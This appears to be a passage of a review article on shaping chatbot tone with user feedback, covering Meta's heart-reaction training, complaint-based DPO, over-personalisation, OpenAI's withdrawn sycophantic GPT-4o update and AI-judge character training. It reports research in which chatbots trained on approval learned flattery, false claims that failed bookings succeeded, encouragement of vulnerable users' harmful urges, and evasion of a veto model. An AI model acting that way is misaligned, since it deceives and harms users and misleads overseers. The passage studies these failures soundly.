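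The researchers then trained a larger Llama model with three rewards. Two came from reward models for helpfulness and safety, both built from trainers' judgements, and the third came from the predictor of hearts. The researchers kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to the resulting chatbots, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

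| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 9.7% rise is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%, and the real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

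This is good evidence that a behavioural signal from real users can change how a chatbot talks. The replies became more positive and "bubbly", with more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. But the helpfulness score fell by 16%, which suggests the chatbot became less useful. Han and colleagues claim to have maintained helpfulness and safety, but a fall that large is hard to describe as maintaining helpfulness.

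Trainers' judgements also countered some of the users' preferences. The predictor sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users seldom put a heart on one. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to correct this.

The chatbot learned to say "bye" more often because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts kept answering "Bye!" Even the version with a lower weight replied to a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

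This is a small example of the problem Byrnes describes, and the ordinary remedy of having people read the replies worked. They saw what was wrong and concluded that the weight on hearts was too high. The team also suggested rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but didn't test this. A program could count every "bye" once somebody had noticed the fault, but the rate of hearts didn't reveal it because that rate was going up.

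The two heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Training on conversation length would presumably have encouraged more of them. The choice of signal therefore helps set the standard for a chatbot's manner. People at the company make that choice, and Han and colleagues admit that it often begins with "vibes".

### Turning a correction into a comparison

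A complaint, unlike a heart reaction, can explain what was wrong with a reply, and a company can use the explanation to write a better one. The company then has a preferred and a rejected reply to the same message, which it would otherwise pay a trainer to provide. In 2024, Taiwei Shi and colleagues built the WildFeedback dataset in roughly this way. They used a language model to find dissatisfied users in WildChat and to write replies closer to what those users wanted.

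Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study by Meta and Johns Hopkins University, developed the method further. Suppose the woman with the burnt sauce gets the effusive reply and answers, "Skip the pep talk, they'll be here in an hour." The method has five steps:

1. A language model sorts users' messages and identifies this one as a renewed attempt with feedback. Such messages made up 26.5% of all user messages in WildChat, compared with 1.25% for praise.
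2. A model reads the user's other conversations and writes a short description of her preferences, such as "likes brisk, practical answers".
3. The chatbot rewrites its reply in the light of the complaint, leaving out the pep talk.
4. A reward model scores both versions. If the rewrite scores lower than the original, the researchers discard the pair. They also filter out pairs of poor overall quality.
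5. The researchers train the chatbot on the remaining pairs with DPO, and include the description of the user in the prompt.

Both replies in the resulting pair answer her original message, not her complaint, so the chatbot learns to skip the pep talk before anyone objects. Including the description should help it learn that skipping it suits people like her, rather than everyone who burns a sauce.

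The experiment used real user messages from WildChat but replaced the ChatGPT replies that the users had read. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, write new replies. A user's request for something shorter might therefore follow a Llama reply that was already short. This probably made the complaints less useful than they would be to a company with its own logs.

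To test the result, Jin and colleagues took 100 WildChat users and set aside the last five conversations of each. They used OpenAI's o3 model to compare each trained chatbot's replies with ChatGPT's originals and judge which better suited the user's apparent tastes, which better followed the request, and which the user would prefer overall. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version of Llama won. The last column shows the results when the chatbot also received a description of the user.

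| Version of Llama | Suits the user's tastes | Follows the request | Overall | Overall, with a description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Trained on rewrites made without the complaint | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| Trained on rewrites made with the complaint | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Trained on general reward scores | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
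| Trained on reward scores that depend on the user | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 52.5 |

Training on replies rewritten using the user's complaint raised the overall win rate by 19.5 points over ordinary Llama. Training on rewrites made without the complaint raised it by 13.8 points, so most of the improvement came from having the model write another reply and keeping the good ones. The complaints added the other 5.7 points, or 7.6 points when the chatbots also had a description of the user.

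The filter mattered more than the complaints. Without it, training on users' complaints improved the overall win rate by only 2.5 points. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the raw data, which contains harmful feedback, poor prompts and complaints that conflict with earlier requests. The reward model that filtered these out was trained on preferences collected beforehand. The method therefore avoids paying trainers to judge these particular replies, but it still depends on earlier judgements of quality.

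Ten people also judged 50 replies each without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the version trained with complaints to ordinary Llama 72.6% of the time. This confirms that the training as a whole improved the replies, but not that the complaints helped, because the judges didn't compare this version with the one trained on rewrites made without complaints. They also weren't the WildChat users whose tastes were in question.

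None of these scores measures tone separately from usefulness. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of following instructions judged by GPT-4 Turbo, training on the complaints made almost no difference after adjusting for response length. The version trained with them won 35.2% of comparisons, compared with 34.7% for the version trained without them.

A further experiment dealt only with correctness. The researchers took 10,000 faulty solutions to maths problems and added comments from simulated users, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the corrected solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users knew which step was wrong because human annotators had already marked the errors. Jin and colleagues present this as learning from lightweight, realistic feedback, but a real user who needs help with a maths problem may not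 be able to find the mistake.

A company that trains on complaints also needs a broad range of users, because a few very active ones can't represent everyone else, even if they supply plenty of complaints. Jin and colleagues found that training on data from 1,268 people gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten.

### Adapting to one person

Jin and colleagues also had a language model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. It classed 84.5% as preferring serious, formal and professional replies and 4.9% as preferring casual, friendly and humorous ones. A company that trained on these inferences would make its chatbot more formal, whereas Meta's users rewarded its chatbot for becoming bubblier.

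The two groups used different products, and people who use a chatbot for work may want a different manner from those who use it for company. The WildChat figures may also mix how users want the chatbot to write for them with how they want it to talk to them. For example, someone who asks for ten formal cover letters might enjoy a joke between requests.

The last row of the table above shows the result of fitting replies to each user instead of to the average user. Llama wrote 64 replies to each request. A reward model scored them using the description of the user, and the researchers used the highest and lowest scoring replies as a training pair. This works even when the user has never complained about a reply, because the description can come from their other conversations. All users share the same trained chatbot, which learns to adjust its replies to the description it receives.

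Compared with training on general scores, this improved the fit with users' tastes by 8.3 points and the overall result by 3.4. Some of the gain in fit may arise because o3, which judged it, also inferred each user's tastes from past conversations. If both models wrongly inferred from a user's cover letters that the user likes formal writing, o3 would count a formal reply as a success.

PRISM-X found a smaller benefit from individual tuning, about 1.5 points out of 100. The two scales aren't comparable, but the PRISM-X result deserves more weight because the ratings came from the people whose tastes the tuning was meant to match.

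Simply giving a chatbot a description of the user can make it worse. In Jin and colleagues' tests, all five versions of Llama followed requests slightly less well with a description than without one, and ordinary Llama's overall win rate fell from 32.5% to 31.3%. In Wu's test on Reddit users, a description that was never updated led to correct predictions for 57% of people, no better than with no information about them.

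### Applying a taste where it doesn't belong

A description can do harm partly because the chatbot may apply a preference at the wrong moment, as in the tests by Feng and colleagues. Researchers call this over-personalisation. A user who likes sarcasm might ask for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler and get a sarcastic one. If the landlord reads it, the mistake can be worse than forgetting her preference.

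In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, published in September 2026, Jang, Jun and Lee found that chatbots can often identify irrelevant preferences but may still use them in a reply. They gave language models a request and a list of the user's preferences, some relevant and some not. When asked only which preferences applied, Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the irrelevant ones on one benchmark. When asked to write a reply that reflected the preferences selectively, the same model used the irrelevant ones heavily, and an AI judge scored this leakage at 9.44 out of 10.

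Jang and colleagues then asked models to decide which preferences applied before writing the reply. On the same benchmark, Gemma's leakage fell to 1.83, but Gemma also became worse at using the preferences that did apply. A smaller model, Ministral 3 8B, rejected 84% of the irrelevant preferences when it only had to decide which applied, but just 19% when it also had to write a reply. In most of the tests, models made more errors by following a wrong decision than by ignoring a correct one. Allowing one model to reason for longer made almost no difference.

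To find out what changed, the researchers looked at the probabilities that a model gave to the labels "Apply" and "Suppress" and calculated a score for each preference:

s = ln P(Apply) − ln P(Suppress)

The model applies a preference if its score is above zero. Suppose the preference for short paragraphs scores +2 for the landlord's letter and the preference for sarcasm scores −2. The model correctly applies the first and ignores the second. If the instruction to write a letter then adds 3 to each score, they become +5 and +1, and the model applies both preferences even though the gap between them hasn't changed.

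Jang and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Just telling a model that it would have to write an answer pushed its scores towards "Apply" before it had written anything, but its ability to separate relevant from irrelevant preferences stayed largely intact. In the invented example, subtracting 3 from both scores would restore the right decisions. The researchers tested a similar correction, using separate data to estimate how much to subtract. It reduced leakage and largely preserved the use of relevant preferences.

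These tests used benchmark scenarios and an AI judge rather than real users, and they measured whether a preference appeared in a reply, not how much anyone minded. They also covered preferences in general, not only those about tone. Still, the finding suggests that a company may be able to reduce over-personalisation without having trainers label every situation in which a preference applies.

Training on personal rewards could make the problem worse. If a reward model gives extra points to replies that match a user's description, the chatbot may learn to display her tastes whether or not they suit the task. Her reaction may not correct this. If she deletes the sarcasm from a letter asking her landlord to fix the boiler, the company could conclude that she no longer likes sarcasm, when she only thought it didn't suit the letter.

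## When user behaviour and human judgement disagree

In April 2025, test users liked a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and came back to it more often. The OpenAI staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was off. OpenAI sided with the test users and released the new version, but withdrew it within days.

### HH and the vibe check

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023 the company began tracking how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research than about visitor numbers. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure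 of success.

For that month's update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then compared these in A/B tests, and a version called HH internally (unrelated to the HH dataset of human comparisons) was the clear winner. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

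HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to it and found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the performance numbers in its decision.

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to tone down the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring GG, a version from late March.

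GG was one of the updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because reverting to an older version would have lost recent gains in maths, science and coding. In August, the company released GPT-5, a less validating default model.

### What OpenAI says went wrong

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

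The employees who spoke to the Times said more bluntly that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But OpenAI's post gives no results for a version trained without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' clicks rather than the other changes.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing because some expert testers were more worried about the change in tone and style, though some said the model felt slightly off. In the Times account, the team had a name for the fault and a channel for discussing it. Both could be true if the team talked about sycophancy on Slack but the formal test results used vaguer words. OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer its own version, since ignoring vague unease about style is much easier to excuse than ignoring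 a specific complaint about flattery. The Times, for its part, relied partly on anonymous employees.

The accounts agree that people noticed a problem, that OpenAI's launch process had no automatic test for it, and that the company went ahead because the users in the A/B test seemed happy. OpenAI now says this was the wrong decision.

Complaints from users also helped lead OpenAI to withdraw HH, so this wasn't simply a case of users being wrong and staff being right. One plausible explanation is that flattery is hard to recognise in a single conversation. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant may simply be pleased, and an A/B test records that reaction. They would realise that the praise means nothing if they saw twenty screenshots of ChatGPT calling twenty different plans brilliant.

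### How approval changes which reply wins

The effect of adding users' approval to the reward is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about their plan to open a café. A candid reply points out that the rent would exceed the likely takings. It scores 0.8 with trainers and 0.5 with users. A flattering reply praises the plan and scores 0.5 with trainers and 0.9 with users. If w is the weight on users' approval, the combined reward is:

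reward = (1 − w) × trainers' score + w × users' score

The candid reply scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one scores 0.5 + 0.4w. The scores are equal when w is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and above that the flattering reply scores higher.

| Weight on users' approval (w) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

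The trainers judge the flattering reply to be worse by the same margin in every row, but their opinion counts for less from one row to the next.

The example also shows how changes that each look safe could cause trouble together. Suppose the trainers' signal has a weight of 1, and developers add two signals that both follow users' approval, each with a weight of 0.5. With only one of them, approval makes up a third of the total weight (0.5/1.5), and the candid reply scores higher. With both, approval makes up half and the flattering reply scores higher, so an engineer who tested each addition separately would miss the problem. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so this shows only that its explanation is possible.

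No single weight w on user behaviour is safe for every conversation, because the threshold above which the flattering reply wins depends on how strong the trainers' and users' preferences are. The threshold equals the trainers' preference for the candid reply divided by the sum of that preference and the users' preference for the flattering one. If someone shares a poem about their late father, trainers might prefer the candid reply by only 0.1 and users the flattering one by 0.6, so the flattering reply wins once w exceeds about 0.14.

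The new reward had trained HH to get thumbs-up clicks from users and avoid thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI then chose between finished versions using A/B tests whose measures included those same clicks. A good result in the A/B test was therefore weak evidence that the new reward was working as intended.

### An early warning from simulated users

About six months before HH, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training on approval could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training and trained it further in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, a second language model gave the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the approved replies more likely.

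In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs and approved when it encouraged those urges, so it learned to encourage them. In another, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. These habits appeared within a few rounds.

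The researchers had designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so it isn't very surprising that the model learned to behave badly. In their next, more worrying experiment, 98% of the therapy users were sensible and only 2% would approve of harmful encouragement. The background text for that 2% hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Other differences in the background text also worked as cues, even without any hint that a user was gullible.

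A company that watched only its averages would probably miss this. If the vulnerable 2% approved of half the replies before training and all of them afterwards, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, which looks like a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal it either, because the model trained with 2% of users vulnerable scored about the same as the original.

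The experiment shows the effect of training on this kind of feedback, but not how many real people would give it. In 2025 OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. Neither figure measures how many people would click thumbs-up on harmful encouragement. HH also failed in a different way, by flattering people so indiscriminately that many noticed.

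### Do people prefer to hear that they are right?

Experiments mostly confirm that people like sycophantic replies, although how strongly they prefer them depends a lot on what researchers compare those replies with.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) contains the largest set of experiments on personal disputes. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants who got a sycophantic chatbot rated its replies about 9% higher for quality than those who got a non-sycophantic one. They also trusted it more and reported a 13% greater likelihood of using it again for similar questions.

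That is a stated intention, whereas HH's users actually returned more. The study also compared two extremes. According to the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite of all three. People may therefore have preferred the first partly because they disliked being condemned by a machine. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

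Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral version, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. In one of their studies, 500 people had short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it was the easiest to talk to and understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The preference for sycophancy therefore remained in a fairer comparison, although almost half the participants chose one of the other two chatbots.

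Users don't always approve more of a chatbot that flatters them more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one OpenAI model. The baseline had no special instructions, an "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the baseline. Participants also rated the objective version as less respectful than each of the others. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust.

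The baseline was already fairly sycophantic, which may explain why adding more sycophancy made little difference. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers on a test of common misconceptions, the objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. These figures suggest that a company could avoid the worst sycophancy without losing approval, but might lose some if it made the chatbot more resistant to pressure than the baseline.

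Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the chatbot's warmth as well as its willingness to disagree, so participants may have objected to how the objective version disagreed rather than to the disagreement itself. If so, trainers could recover some of the lost approval by teaching the chatbot to disagree more tactfully. The number of messages people exchanged with the four versions didn't differ significantly, so a company that looked only at conversation length would have missed the clear difference in ratings.

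### What agreement does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues argue that sycophantic replies do harm as well as please users. If they are right, a company has a reason not to simply give users what they like. In their live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

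Their judgement may not have got worse, though. Nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, and the non-sycophantic chatbot was instructed to disapprove regardless, so it may have talked some participants out of a correct view. The other two experiments are better evidence. In these, 1,605 people imagined themselves as the writer in disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The sycophantic reply again made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends.

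In one of those two experiments, the researchers also made some replies sound warm and human and others neutral and machine-like. Whether a reply endorsed people's behaviour affected how right they felt and how willing they were to repair things, but its tone had no significant effect. A company could therefore remove every emoji and compliment from a chatbot's replies without changing its harmful readiness to agree.

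A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them, even without praising them. In the experiment reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. The rule was that the numbers had to be even. Someone who guessed "multiples of four" might get examples such as 8, 12 and 16, which fit the guess, but never 6, which would show that the guess was too narrow. An ordinary chatbot behaved much like one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Of the participants who instead got random examples of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the rate with the ordinary chatbot. Users misled in this way have no reason to click thumbs-down.

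Over longer periods the measured effects are small. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either discuss personal matters with one of their three chatbots every other day for three weeks or use no chatbot. At the end, those with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as before, and became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

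In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that, compared with the neutral chatbot, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party in a conflict more or make them worse at seeing the other side. Cheng and colleagues measured something slightly different, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it suggests that their effects would have been smaller with a neutral comparison.

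Some users say a chatbot's validation helped them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes people who used ChatGPT as an accessible source of therapeutic support, including one whose life and mental health improved. Other users lost motivation when they realised their confidence in their work rested on flattery. A thumbs-up given at the time would not distinguish these users from those who were helped.

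### Trainers reward flattery too

Trainers' choices favour sycophancy, as users' clicks do, so a company can't avoid it just by ignoring clicks and relying on trainers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two replies. The study described each pair using 23 features, such as whether one reply was more truthful or agreed more with the user, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices when the others stayed the same. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. People were also more likely to choose a reply if it was more truthful.

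This evidence is slightly less damaging to trainers than it sounds. As Williams and colleagues point out, the people who produced this dataset were talking to the model, so a reply that agreed with the user was agreeing with the person about to rate it. A Project Lily reviewer reads a stranger's conversation and isn't flattered in this way. The model also has no information about that reviewer, so it can't learn to exploit one reviewer's particular weaknesses as it might exploit a user's.

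*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a later re-examination, also found a weaker effect. It covers three collections of human preferences, including the Anthropic data, and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The preference for validation was often largest when agreeing was the right thing to do.

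Example replies can cause the problem too, even without ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained models on replies rewritten to be warmer. The rewrites were meant to use caring, personal language, validate the user's feelings and sound like a trusted friend, while keeping every factual detail the same. The trained models still made more errors and became more sycophantic.

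This need not conflict with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that a warm tone did no harm to people's judgement, because their experiment fixed what each reply said and changed only how it sounded. Trainers can't hold content fixed in this way. A model that learns to sound like a trusted friend may also learn to avoid contradicting people, as trusted friends tend to do. Trainers who write warm examples should therefore check the model's accuracy afterwards, even if every example was accurate.

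OpenAI's Model Behavior team had helped change ChatGPT's voice from that of a cautious robot to that of a warm, empathetic friend before it objected to HH. Human judgement therefore helped to reveal the fault in HH, but it had also helped set the direction that HH took too far.

### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to give users' approval less weight. Meta's experiment with heart reactions partly tested this, and a lower weight reduced the side effects without removing them, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure sycophancy. A cap on that weight would also have to be low enough for the conversations where users most want flattery, such as the one about the poem, and might then lose useful feedback about everything else.

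Williams and colleagues tested two other repairs with their simulated users. The first was to mix ordinary safety training data into each round, making up as much as 75% of the data in some runs. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

They then had another language model veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the veto worked reliably. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from falsely reporting successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. The veto model checked for obvious harm, and suggesting that someone reconsider a trip doesn't look harmful.

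OpenAI first responded to the HH affair by announcing that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it reported no test of this. The idea sounds sensible, since the person with the café plan might give the flattering reply a thumbs-up today and regret it after a year of losses. If users rated the candid reply 0.7 and the flattering one 0.4 after seeing the consequences, the candid reply in the earlier example would score higher overall for any value of w.

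Much depends on what counts as long-term, though. Daily return visits are a longer-term signal than a click, and they favoured HH. Asking people again later doesn't necessarily help either. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the sycophantic chatbot kept rating their conversations as more helpful than people who used the neutral one did, and they increasingly felt that it understood them. A delayed rating is useful only if the user has since seen evidence that the advice was bad, and many people will never find out, for example, that an apology would have saved a friendship.

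Cheng and colleagues suggest training for long-term social outcomes instead, such as whether people's relationships improve, but they didn't test it either. A company would have to ask users about their lives weeks after a conversation, and only some would answer. It would also struggle to separate the effect of one reply from everything else in their lives. OpenAI and MIT researchers followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a good reason not to treat frequent visits as evidence of benefit, though it doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

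Another option is to let people choose, as OpenAI now does by offering ChatGPT personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". This helps users who find flattery irritating but does little for those who like it, and most participants in the blind comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues picked the sycophantic chatbot.

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch if testers' impressions point to problems with the model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more influence, add automatic tests for sycophancy and consider an extra trial phase with volunteers. Project Lily, which came later, applies human correction to the training data rather than to the launch decision.

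A human veto would have stopped HH, but one success is weak evidence of how well the method works in general. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they object to every change in tone, a veto would mostly preserve the tone they are used to. Testers would also miss the kind of targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues produced, unless some of them pretended to be gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

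The veto also has to withstand commercial pressure. Some users found the less flattering GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, according to four employees who spoke to the Times, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

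## AI judges in place of trainers

The Model Behavior team noticed HH's flattery by talking to it, but people can test only a limited number of chatbot versions and conversations. An AI judge can read millions of conversations and apply the same written instructions to each. Companies can use these judges to train how a chatbot talks and to check it afterwards.

### From a principle to a vote

The approach goes back to Constitutional AI, a method published in 2022 by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. The "constitution" is a list of written principles. In the first half, a model drafts a reply, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and developers train the model to imitate the rewrites. In the second half, a model chooses which of two replies better fits a principle, and developers use these choices instead of trainers' choices to train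 a reward model. Bai and colleagues used the model's choices for harmlessness but still relied on people's comparisons for helpfulness.

The same procedure can shape tone. For the user with the scorched sauce, the principle might be "Choose the reply that is more practical and less effusive." The judge receives the principle, her message and the two replies, and must answer "1" or "2". Developers can see the probability it gives to each answer. If it gives 0.9 to the restrained reply, they can count that as one vote or keep the fraction, which contains more information than a trainer's click. But the fraction measures the model's confidence, not how many people would agree.

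Language models often favour a reply because of its position, so careful developers ask twice, swapping the order the second time. If the model gives the restrained reply a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the average is 0.75. The score gap that best fits this average is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.1. The first answer alone would have given 2.2, so half of the apparent preference came from the order. The corrected votes can train a reward model or be used directly in DPO, just as trainers' votes can.

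In a 2024 post about Claude's character, Anthropic described extending the method to traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Claude wrote messages relevant to a trait, wrote several replies to each message, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic then trained a reward model on the rankings. Human trainers did not rate the replies, but Anthropic described choosing and adjusting the traits as hands-on work, in which researchers closely checked how each trait changed Claude's behaviour.

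### A published recipe

Anthropic's post didn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat the process. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a full method along with their code, data and models. They gave three small open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google 11 personas, including humorous, loving and malicious ones.

The researchers first wrote a constitution of about ten statements for each persona. Whereas Anthropic's 2023 constitution consisted mostly of instructions for a judge to choose the response that was "more" of some quality, these statements are in the first person so that a model can act on them directly. The humorous persona, for example, is not afraid to "gently tease" and looks for ways to bring levity even to serious topics.

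Next, the researchers assembled a set of requests for the models to answer. They took some from an existing general collection. For the rest, they wrote several prompts by hand for each statement in the constitution and had a language model produce many more like them. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered all the requests with the constitution in its instructions, and the small model answered them without it. The researchers then used DPO, with β set to 0.1, to train the small model to prefer the larger model's replies to its own.

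The researchers assume that the reply written with the constitution is the better one in each pair, and no person or AI checks this. Skipping that check saves work, but if the larger model makes a tasteless joke to a grieving user, the joke still becomes the preferred reply. The two replies also come from different models, so they may differ in length, layout and favourite phrases as well as in persona. The small model probably learns some of GLM's habits along with the humour.

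In the last stage, which Maiya and colleagues call introspection, the partly trained model writes its own training data. It answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also generates 2,000 conversations with itself. The nonchalant version of Meta's Llama, for example, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers then trained the model to imitate all 12,000 texts, because they wanted it to learn details of the character that the constitution leaves out. Some of the model's manner therefore comes from text that no person wrote or approved.

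The training changed how the models talked, but not necessarily what they would do. When asked where to buy steroids, every version shown refused. The original Llama said only that it couldn't help, the sarcastic version joked about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the caring one gently suggested healthier approaches.

The new manner also persisted better after introspection. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual voice, and a trained version then responded to "Tell me more". A separate program classified the persona from this second reply. For Llama, the program's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.79 after the DPO stage alone and 0.95 after introspection. In another test, user messages included an instruction to drop any role play. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often reverted to the standard helpful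 assistant, while those trained on a persona mostly kept it.

Some of the other results depend on an AI judge whose independence is doubtful. Maiya and colleagues had GLM 4.5 Air decide which of two in-character replies was more coherent, and discarded any verdict that changed when the replies were swapped. GLM chose the trained Llama over a Llama with the persona in its prompt 89.2% of the time. But GLM had also written the replies that the trained Llama learned from, so it may partly have been favouring its own style. The fully trained models also beat versions that had only been through the DPO stage 75% to 88% of the time. Favouritism is a less likely explanation for that result, since both had learned from GLM. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend adding human raters.

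They also report that training a character has little or no effect on general ability, except with the malicious persona. But in their results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Alibaba's Qwen fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing, with standard errors of about one point. Google's Gemma improved slightly with the same two personas, so they don't always reduce accuracy. But Ibrahim and colleagues had also found that training for warmth made models less accurate, and a judge that scores only character would miss that loss.

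### How closely AI judges agree with people

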